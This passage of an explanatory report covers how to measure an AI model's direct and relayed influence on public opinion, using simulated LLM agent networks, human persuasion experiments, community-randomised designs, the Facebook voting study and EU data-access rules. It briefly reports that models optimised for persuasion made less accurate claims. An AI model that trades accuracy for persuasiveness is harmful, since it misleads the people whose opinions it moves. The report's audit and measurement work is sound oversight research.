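change in belief = constant + Σ_c k_c × (exposures through channel c) + error

The coefficient k_c is the change that goes with one more exposure through channel c when the other counts stay the same. (The paper writes it as β, the letter used here for direct weight.)

### Direct and relayed effects with two persuaders

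The table gives the coefficients for runs with two persuaders, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. Positive numbers mean movement towards the supporter of the statement, and negative numbers towards the opponent. The brackets show the range over four versions of the regression. The first has no controls, and the others successively add controls for the agent and round, the network and topic, and the agent's previous belief.

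| Channel | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter, direct | 0.55 (0.55 to 0.78) | 0.42 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.25 (0.25 to 0.29) | 0.31 (0.31 to 0.64) |
| Opponent, direct | −0.69 (−0.69 to −0.60) | −0.55 (−0.55 to −0.43) | −0.37 (−0.37 to −0.26) | −0.50 (−0.62 to −0.41) |
| Supporter, relayed | −0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.27) | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
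| Opponent, relayed | −0.17 (−0.35 to −0.02) | −0.22 (−0.45 to −0.03) | −0.04 (−0.12 to −0.02) | −0.53 (−0.60 to −0.28) |

The direct coefficients were significant at p < 0.001 for every model in every version. The relayed coefficients were less consistently significant. The opponent's were significant for all four models in the first version, lost significance when the researchers controlled for network and topic, and regained it when they added previous belief. The supporter's were significantly positive for only two models, even in the first version.

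An agent saw each persuader directly about 50 times over the ten rounds. The researchers calculate that the direct channel adds up to 16 to 26 points for the supporter and 22 to 32 for the opponent, depending on the model, while the opponent's relayed channel adds up to 1.5 to 5.3 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed exposure to the opponent's content was associated with as large a shift as a direct one. Even for that model, the relayed total of at most 5.3 points implies no more than about ten relayed exposures per agent, so the direct channel still accounted for most of the opponent's influence.

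The researchers describe these figures as "controlled associations rather than randomized causal effects". The simulation did not assign exposures at random, and an agent already moving towards a persuader's view might follow or reply to that persuader and so see more of its posts. The relayed figures may also be too low, because reposts are easier to trace in a log than opinions that an agent has adopted and restated in its own words.

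### When there is only one persuader

With a single persuader, the regression coefficients were close to zero. None exceeded 0.09 points per exposure, and the signs changed from one version to another. Yet in the four sparser networks, between 69% and 83% of the agents ended at least 10 points closer to the persuader's side.

One possible explanation is that the first few posts did most of the persuading. The number of exposures in a given round would then be a poor guide to the total effect. When an assistant has no strong rival, an auditor could therefore find small coefficients per exposure and miss a large total influence.

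Changing the message and running the whole network again avoids this problem. In a small follow-up with four of the statements and 32 runs, the researchers reversed the persuader's opening post and kept everything else the same. With one persuader, the average belief of GPT-4.1 agents rose by 4.9 points from the first round to the last with the original post, and fell by 10.7 with the reversed one. For GPT-4o agents, the rise shrank from 5.6 points to 0.8. These differences include relayed influence, because every agent could react to every other agent's changed posts.

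A denser network also seemed to weaken a lone persuader's influence but strengthen the supporter's when there were two persuaders. In the densest network, 65% of all possible follow links existed, compared with 10% to 26% in the others. With one persuader, 22% to 52% of agents in the dense network moved at least 10 points towards the persuader, well below the share in the sparser networks. With two, 49% to 68% of agents in the dense network moved that far towards the supporter, compared with 37% to 55% in the others. The researchers suggest that other agents' posts drown out a lone persuader in a dense network, whereas with two persuaders the extra links reinforce whichever side takes the lead.

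This result comes from one dense network, and the part of it that involves a single persuader has a simpler explanation. In those runs, the researchers set agents' initial beliefs by their closeness to the persuader, so nearly everyone in the dense network agreed with it from the start and agreement had little room to rise. This does not explain the result with two persuaders, where initial beliefs were balanced. Even if the drowning-out effect is real, it may not apply to an assistant that people consult in private, because its answers do not compete with other posts.

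### When visible links mislead

A follow link shows that a message could reach someone, and an exposure log shows that it did. Neither shows how much the reader took from it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish the network of visible exposure from the network of actual influence. In their model, the share of person i's attention that really goes to person j is

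A_ij = s_ij^(1/w) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/w)

Here s_ij is i's exposure to j multiplied by j's centrality, and w is the width of attention. Suppose a reader's scores for three contacts are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With w = 1, the contacts' shares of attention equal their scores. With w = 10, the shares are nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. With w = 0.1, the first contact gets more than 99% of the attention.

Narrow attention reduces the number of people whose knowledge counts. In simulated groups of 12 with a few well-connected members, the group's estimate was worth about 9.8 independent opinions with wide attention and 3.0 with narrow attention. Where everyone had the same number of contacts, it was worth 12 in both cases. Liu and colleagues also prove that if everyone attends mainly to one person, and that person attends mainly to one other, then with sufficiently narrow attention the estimate is worth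 at most 8 independent opinions in a group of any size.

In one experiment, eight language-model agents had to pool their clues to solve puzzles while a central agent insisted on a wrong answer. The test program narrowed the agents' attention by leaving some contacts' messages out of each agent's prompt. The group was right 73% of the time with wide attention and 8% with narrow attention. Without the stubborn agent, the figures were 72% and 58%. The experiment shows how narrow attention affects a group, but because the program set the width, it doesn't show how narrow the attention of models or people normally is.

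An auditor who calculates H from visible links can underestimate an assistant's influence if people's actual attention is concentrated on a user. The following example applies the earlier formulas and is not from Liu and colleagues. Ten people all follow one another, everyone has an anchoring weight of 0.2, and one person consults the assistant with a direct weight of 0.2. If everyone divides their attention equally among the other nine, as the visible links suggest, H is 0.09. If the other nine in fact give 90% of their peer attention to the user, H is 0.30, and the assistant exceeds a limit of 0.25 that it seemed to be far below. If the group instead concentrated its attention on someone who never used the assistant, H would be only 0.06.

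The earlier margin for errors in W does not help much here, because so much attention is misplaced that the margin comes to 0.54, more than the network-free bound of 0.5. That bound and the bound of 0.41 from average weights still hold. But both depend on direct weight, which narrow attention could also raise if the assistant is the source a person attends to most. An auditor therefore has to measure direct weight from changes in people's opinions, not from the assistant's share of their screen.

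Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy that lowers a source's weight as it takes up more of the group's attention. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy with narrow attention from 8% to 67%. In a deduction game with 16 agents, it raised accuracy from zero to only 24%, compared with 59% for wide attention. A platform that ranked posts this way would make its users' network positions more equal, so a limit on the assistant's influence would depend less on which users consulted it.

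### When relays distort the message

The formula for H assumes that contacts pass on opinions accurately. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested this by storing each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. When an agent spoke, the model turned the number into a comment. In a second call, the model rated how strongly the comment supported one side, and listeners updated their own numbers from that rating by a fixed rule. The log therefore contained both what a speaker believed and what the listeners heard, so the two could be compared.

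Twenty agents, who all heard one another, discussed whether a fictional town should keep its roads (0) or expand its railway (100). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a speaker whose opinion was 35 came across as 24, while opinions in favour of rail came across roughly unchanged. Llama 4 Scout shifted every comment towards roads. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini exaggerated opinions on both sides, so their errors largely cancelled out.

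Agents with almost no anchoring reached a consensus, which should have been near their initial average of 50. The consensus was 50 with GPT-5.4 and 44 with GPT-5.4 mini, but 15 with Claude and 1 with Llama. In populations that mixed stubborn and more open agents, final opinions stayed close to the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction for all four models, with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99.

Simple arithmetic shows why anchoring makes such a difference. Suppose every message comes across d points lower than the speaker meant, and everyone has an anchoring weight λ. Average opinion then eventually falls by

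d (1 − λ) / λ

points. For an error of 2 points, the fall is 4.7 points with λ = 0.3 and 18 points with λ = 0.1. With no anchoring, opinion falls by 2 points every round until it reaches the end of the scale. By the paper's own formulas, the agents with almost no anchoring had a λ of about 0.03, so a steady error of one point per message would be enough to explain Claude's drift of 35 points. Liu and colleagues prove a more general version. If agents depart from the updating rule by at most δ in each round, their opinions stay within δ/λ of the rule's prediction, where λ is the smallest anchoring weight in the group.

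A constant error of this kind does not change H, because it moves opinion by the same amount whatever the assistant answers. An auditor comparing opinions before and after the assistant's launch would still see the shift, and could wrongly attribute it to the assistant.

### The source that simulated people share

The belief layer had to supply anchoring because language models show little of it on their own. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and fitted several updating rules to the results. The weight on an agent's initial opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their starting positions.

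The biggest improvement came from adding a fixed opinion, specific to the model and topic, towards which all the agents drifted. This reduced the error in predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The fixed opinion's weight was between 0.17 and 0.37.

The fitted rule has the same form as the rule with an assistant, with the model's fixed opinion in place of the answer a. Applying the formula β / (β + λ) to the fitted weights gives that opinion between 88% and 100% of the long-run total. In effect, the simulated people were already consulting one shared assistant, the model that played them all. Probine and colleagues do not calculate this share, and they caution that the fixed opinion may partly reflect the prompts and the way they scored posts.

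*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* similarly reports that, with two persuaders, average beliefs ended close to the opinion the model gave when asked without any network. A simulation therefore has no neutral population against which to measure an assistant's influence, so researchers need to record the model's own opinion first, as this study did.

### What carries over to people

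The logging method could also be used with people. A platform could record the author, reader, route and origin of each item for users who agreed to take part, and researchers could count direct and relayed exposures separately. The researchers would have to adapt the rest of the method. People scroll past items that a log counts as seen, and they can't report a probability for each of seven answers. Asking for their opinion every week may also make them think harder about rent caps. People also hear opinions away from the platform, so the log would miss some relays.

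None of these simulations includes a check against human data, so their effect sizes can't be assumed to hold for people. Probine and colleagues warn against using populations of language models as substitutes for people without such validation. The simulations could overstate or understate relayed influence. People who hold on to their initial opinions may respond less to relayed messages than these agents did. But the agents were connected only by follow links copied from strangers' accounts, and a voter may respond more to a friend they have trusted for twenty years. To find out which effect is larger, researchers need to vary what an assistant tells real people and measure both their opinions and those of their contacts.

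## Measuring total influence in a human population

Researchers can measure an assistant's total influence on real people in two ways. They can change its answer for whole communities and measure how far average opinion moves, or they can measure each quantity in the formula for H and calculate H from them. A developer that uses the first method still needs to measure these quantities, because changes in them show when an old result no longer holds.

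| Ingredient | How to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight β_i | Give randomly chosen users different answers and compare their opinions before they talk to their contacts | Turning an answer in words into a number |
| Anchoring weight λ_i | Expose people to randomly chosen opinions over several weeks and see how strongly their initial view still pulls them back | People may adopt new anchors during the study |
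| Who listens to whom (W) | Ask people whom they discuss the subject with, and compare their replies with message logs | Neither source shows how much a listener takes in |
| Overlap in use | Match the usage logs of people who consent with those of their contacts | Many contacts will not consent |
| Persistence | Survey the same people after a week, a month and several months | People drop out, and other events change their opinions |

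Recent experiments with AI systems provide evidence about direct weight and persistence, but much less about the other three.

### How far AI systems move the people they talk to

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A model the researchers had optimised for persuasion moved people by 15.9 points on average compared with a control group, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.1. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

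Effects were smaller when people already knew a lot about the choice. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

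The evidence on personalised arguments is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, when given basic facts about its opponents in short debates, was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear winner. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than one point on average. Their much larger sample makes a big general advantage from personalisation unlikely, though an assistant with years of a user's history has far more information about that user than either study provided.

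All of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and in most of them researchers told the AI to persuade. An ordinary answer about rent caps might change people's opinions less. The participants talked to the AI alone, and nobody surveyed their friends, so the experiments measured only direct influence.

### Why a shift in points is not a direct weight

A persuasion experiment reports how far opinions moved, whereas β is the movement per point of change in the answer. If the weight a person gives to an answer a comes proportionally from everything else she would have relied on, and she would otherwise have held opinion x, then

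shift = β (a − x)

A published shift of 9 points from an opinion of 45 could mean a direct weight of 0.2, if the AI argued for a position of 90. It could also mean a direct weight of 0.5, if the AI argued for 63.

Because the scale ends at 100, the shift gives a minimum for the average direct weight. If the control group averaged 50 (an invented figure), the AI's position was at most 50 points away, so a shift of 15.9 points would require an average direct weight of at least 0.32. This minimum applies to a model optimised for persuasion, immediately after a conversation.

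To estimate β, researchers need at least two groups that use the same assistant but get different answers. If average opinion ends at 48 in the group given an answer of 40 and at 52 in the group given an answer of 60, β is (52 − 48)/(60 − 40), or 0.2, whatever people would have thought without the assistant. Independent readers could rate each answer on the scale that participants use. Comparison with a control group measures the presence effect instead.

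In the updating rule, people give the answer its weight in every round, but most participants in the persistence experiments had one conversation. If less than half of the effect remains after a month, someone who asks about rent caps once a year has a much lower long-run direct weight than someone who asks every week. An estimate of β therefore has to specify how often people ask.

### Why randomising users hides relayed influence

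Developers routinely run A/B tests, which randomly assign each user one of two versions of a product. These tests can estimate β but will miss most relayed influence, because users who got the old answer also hear from contacts who got the new one.

Suppose everyone in a set of similar towns has a direct weight of 0.1 and an anchoring weight of 0.3, so that H is 0.25. The developer raises its answer by 10 points for a randomly chosen share of each town, and residents choose their contacts without regard to which answer they got. The updating rule then predicts the following long-run shifts. (This example and the other calculations with β, λ and H in this section are not from published work.)

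| Share who get the new answer | Shift among them | Shift among everyone else | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 2.13 | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| Everyone | 2.50 | – | 2.50 |

If an A/B test changed the assistant's answer for half the town, opinion would rise by 1.75 points in that half and 0.75 points in the other, so the measured effect would be 1 point. Changing the answer for everyone would raise opinion by 2.5 points. The test would measure the same 1-point effect whatever share of the town got the changed answer, because the influence people relay to each other raises both groups equally and cancels out of the comparison.

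Most methods for analysing experiments assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (Fang and Forastiere, 2025) reviews several ways of measuring how one person's treatment affects others.

The most direct method is to randomly choose some communities, change the assistant's answer for all their members, and leave the other communities alone. The difference in average opinion between the two groups, divided by the change in the answer, estimates H, provided opinions have had time to settle. Researchers don't need to estimate W or know who asked the assistant what. They do need to assume partial interference, which means that people influence others only within their own community.

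A two-stage design also separates direct from relayed influence. Researchers first randomly assign each community the share of members who will get the new answer, such as 25% or 75%, and then randomly choose those members. Comparing members who got the new answer with those who kept the old one in the same community measures direct influence. Comparing people who kept the old answer in communities with different shares measures relayed influence, which appears in the table as the rise from 0.38 to 1.13. Intermediate shares would show whether opinion moves only once enough people get the new answer.

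The third approach uses an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces what everyone else received to a simpler measure, such as the share of a person's contacts who got the new answer. Researchers can then compare people with different shares within one connected population. A mapping can miss influence relayed through longer chains. In the example, direct influence contributes 1 point, relays through one contact 0.6, and longer chains the other 0.9. If a person's contacts mostly have contacts that the person doesn't share, researchers using a mapping that counts only immediate contacts would estimate the total at about 1.6 points instead of 2.5.

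Fang and Forastiere's estimators can measure average spillovers without an exposure mapping. They estimate how one person's treatment affects other members of the same community, and how that effect varies with the person's characteristics. The researchers apply the method to an experiment in rural China in which some rice farmers attended intensive sessions about weather insurance. Applied to an assistant, the method could show which kinds of user pass on the most influence, which is information needed to set a limit weighted by network position.

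### The Facebook voting experiment

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly assigned about 61 million adult users to one of three groups. About 60 million people saw a reminder to vote, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder and button without the pictures, and 613,000 saw none of these. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) reported the results in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

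The researchers matched about 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the version with friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The version without pictures had no detectable effect.

To measure relayed influence, Bond and colleagues compared people whose friends had seen the social message with people whose friends had seen nothing. Each close friend who saw the message raised a person's probability of voting by about 0.22 percentage points. They judged closeness by how often two people interacted on Facebook, and found no such effect for more distant friends. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through friends.

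By these estimates, a study of direct effects alone would have missed more than four fifths of the extra votes. Such a large multiplier would be surprising for an assistant's effect on opinion. In the linear rule with equal weights for everyone, total influence is 1 / (β + λ) times direct weight, so a ratio of 340,000 to 60,000 would require β + λ to be only about 0.18. Voting also differs from opinion, since friends can encourage one another to vote without changing anyone's view of the candidates.

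The design makes the total uncertain. Because 98% of users saw the message with pictures, nearly all the friends of people in the control group had seen it. The difference of 0.39 points is therefore the effect of seeing the message when almost everyone else has. Researchers never observed a community without the message, so they had to estimate the total by adding up the effects of individual friends.

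Other researchers have also questioned the statistical test for the friend effect. Bond and colleagues compared their result with results from repeatedly shuffling everyone's group assignments. In *Exact p-Values for Network Interference*, Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2018) explain that this shuffling tests whether the message affected anyone, directly or not. A test for relayed influence has to allow for a direct effect, and they developed methods that do.

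Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with a similar message during the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message again increased voting among both recipients and their close friends, and that the total effect on friends was probably larger than the direct effect. The repeat strengthens the case that recipients influenced their friends, but the two experiments leave the size of that influence uncertain. An assistant's developer could estimate the total effect more reliably by leaving whole communities untreated.

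### How many people a test would need

Suppose a developer changes its answer by 4 points on the 100-point scale, or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If H is 0.25, average opinion moves by 1 point, or 0.01. Individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a two-sided 5% test. If everyone were independent, the number of people in each arm of the experiment would have to be

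n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800

People in one community hear the same local news and talk to each other, so their opinions are correlated. The earlier formula for dependent sources therefore applies, and 1,000 people whose opinions correlate at 0.02 provide only as much information as 48 independent people. With communities of that size, each arm needs 206,000 people, about 21 times as many as it would if their opinions were independent.

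Researchers can save money by changing the answer for all 1,000 members of each community but surveying only 100 of them. They would then need about 29,000 survey participants in each arm, from about 290 communities instead of 206. Even if they surveyed many more members of each community, they would still need almost 200 communities in each arm.

Surveying people before the change helps much more. If earlier opinions correlate at 0.8 with later ones, both for individuals and for community averages, adjusting for them removes 64% of the variance. The number of people required then falls from 206,000 to about 74,000.

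### Showing that influence is below a limit

These sample sizes are for detecting whether the assistant has any influence. Guaranteeing that H is at most B requires evidence that larger values are implausible, so the upper end of the confidence interval has to lie below B.

A result that is not statistically significant does not meet that standard. With ten communities of 1,000 in each arm and an answer change of 4 points, the 95% confidence interval around an estimated H of 0.30 would run from below zero to above 1, so the result would not be significant but would still be compatible with the assistant determining everyone's opinion. If a regulator accepted non-significant results as proof of compliance, developers would have a reason to run small studies.

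The test is most demanding when H is close to the limit. The table assumes communities of 1,000, the same correlation of 0.02, and an 80% chance of success.

| Aim | Change in answer | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Detect influence when H is 0.25 | 4 points | 206,000 |
| Show that H is below 0.25 when it is really 0.15 | 4 points | 1.29 million |
| Show that H is below 0.25 when it is really 0.15 | 20 points | 51,000 |

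A bigger change in the answer makes the test much cheaper to run, but it moves more people's opinions further. A big change may also give the wrong value of H for small changes if people ignore views far from their own.

A separate limit on the most affected person is harder to verify. Researchers cannot see what one person would have believed if the assistant had answered differently, so an experiment can estimate h_i only as an average over a group. They could still compare groups, such as daily users and people who never use the assistant, and apply the network-free bound to the most reliant group.

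### Links between communities and rare topics

Residents of one town also talk to people in others. In the earlier example, suppose people give 10% of their attention to peers in other towns, some with the old answers and some with the new. The measured difference falls from 2.5 points to 2.2, and the estimate of H falls from 0.25 to 0.22. If they give 30%, the estimate is 0.17. This underestimate is dangerous because it could make an assistant appear to meet a limit that it exceeds.

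Researchers could reduce the error by choosing communities with few outside links, such as distant towns or separate workplaces. They could also survey people about outside contacts and correct the estimate. Merging neighbouring towns into larger units would keep more conversations inside each unit, but it would leave fewer units to randomise. Fang and Forastiere also mention the switchback experiment, which moves everyone between the old and new versions over time. This avoids the problem of outside contacts, but opinions from one period would carry over into the next.

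Rare topics cause the opposite problem. If only 5% of residents ask about rent caps, with the same direct weight as before, H is about 0.016. Detecting the effect of a 4-point change would then take about 48 million people in each arm. Verifying a limit of 0.25 would be much easier, because the experiment with 206,000 people in each arm would usually put the upper confidence bound below 0.25. But the result would hold only while the topic stayed rare. A referendum on rent caps could lead every resident to ask the assistant about them within a few weeks and raise H to 0.25.

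Developers could get more data from each community by testing several unrelated topics at once, with a separate random assignment for each. But averaging the results across topics could hide a high H on one of them.

### Privacy and consent

To calculate H from its components, an auditor needs to know who talks to whom, who asks the assistant about politics, and what they think. A list of all three would be valuable to anyone planning to manipulate an election. A community experiment requires much less information. The developer only needs to know which version of the answer each community gets, and a separate survey organisation can collect opinions without seeing anyone's conversations.

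Consent is a harder problem, because users talk to their neighbours and may change the opinions of people who never agreed to a survey. A resident who has never used the assistant can't opt out of the effects of these conversations. After the Facebook experiment, Zittrain (2014) warned in *Engineering an Election* that a company could secretly send voting reminders only to people likely to vote for its preferred side. A developer that learned how to shift a town's opinion on rent caps would have similar power.

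Researchers could limit the harm by testing two answers that experts consider equally defensible, avoiding the months before a vote, and telling residents afterwards what happened. They could also use changes the developer already plans to make. If the developer is about to correct the assistant's forecast on rent caps, for example, it could give the correction to randomly chosen communities first. The rest would get it later, but nobody would get an answer written for the experiment. The delay might have to last months because opinions need time to spread.

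Measuring influence on harmless topics would raise fewer objections, but the results may poorly predict influence on contested ones. An assistant could greatly influence opinions about kitchen appliances but have very little effect on opinions about abortion.

### Who could get the data

An assistant's developer knows what its users ask, and a social media company knows whom its users follow, but neither reliably knows what people believe. An independent research team would therefore need data from at least two companies as well as its own survey.

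Researchers might get the data they need through Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which allows approved researchers to request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the rules for these requests. It lists relationship networks, records of what individuals saw, and A/B test results among the data that researchers might request. Companies may not prevent researchers from combining the data with other sources unless the access conditions require it. Commercial interests can justify stricter security, but not an automatic refusal.

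ChatGPT is the first generative AI service subject to the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The European Commission states in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI's duties include assessing and mitigating systemic risks to electoral processes and fundamental rights.

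Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT those duties cover. The service has 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering retrieval and not conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the two, and argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If Stan is correct, researchers might have no right to data on most answers about rent caps.

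Grok differs from ChatGPT because it is part of X, which the Act already covers. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot had been integrated into a social network, as Grok is. X may also be the more useful place to study relayed influence, since one company holds both Grok's public answers and the links between users.

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the authorities have 80 working days, which they can extend, to decide whether to send a company a data access request. That is 16 weeks, more than three times the five-week interval between checks required in the earlier example with fast-growing reliance. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. In October 2025,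 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

Researchers requesting private data on political opinions would face further conditions. They have to show a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, and the authorities can restrict them to a secure system from which no data leaves. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that helps supervise ChatGPT, specifies that the data must be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate. A request for a city's complete contact network would be hard to justify on those terms, though a request for the average opinion shift in each group of an existing test would be easier.

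Article 40 gives researchers access to data that companies hold, but it does not let them require OpenAI to change its answers in 200 towns. A community experiment would still need the developer's cooperation.

### Does EU law require anyone to measure aggregate influence?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's AI Act clearly covers the biases they found in AI-edited posts. They doubt that judges would treat a slight slant in users' posts as a systemic risk, because it may involve no false statement or breach of rights. The AI Act classes systems "intended to be used" to influence elections as high-risk, but a tool for polishing posts has a different purpose. The Act's disclosure rule for AI-generated text covers only some publications on matters of public interest.

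They also describe the AI Act as not yet in force, although much of it already applies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques has applied since February 2025 and the duties of general-purpose model providers since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026. The main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and education will apply from December 2027.

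The EU has also begun enforcing its AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some of the requests were about outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release.

The strongest counterargument to the Oxford researchers comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to CSET, providers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and an assessor could reasonably consider relayed influence as part of that risk. But the code is voluntary, and an honest answer that influences a whole population is not obviously manipulation, so the counterargument only partly succeeds. None of these rules limits aggregate influence or specifies how developers should measure it.

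Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown that biased edits affect civic discourse or voting. They say that evidence of a causal link could make the AI Act apply, and they call for a large study on a real platform. This could leave regulators waiting for evidence that only the companies can produce. Article 40 partly solves this problem because it covers research to detect and understand a risk, so applicants do not have to prove the risk first.

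The evidence may still come too late for a particular product. People had been using LinkedIn's post-improvement tool for more than two years when the company withdrew it, shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper.
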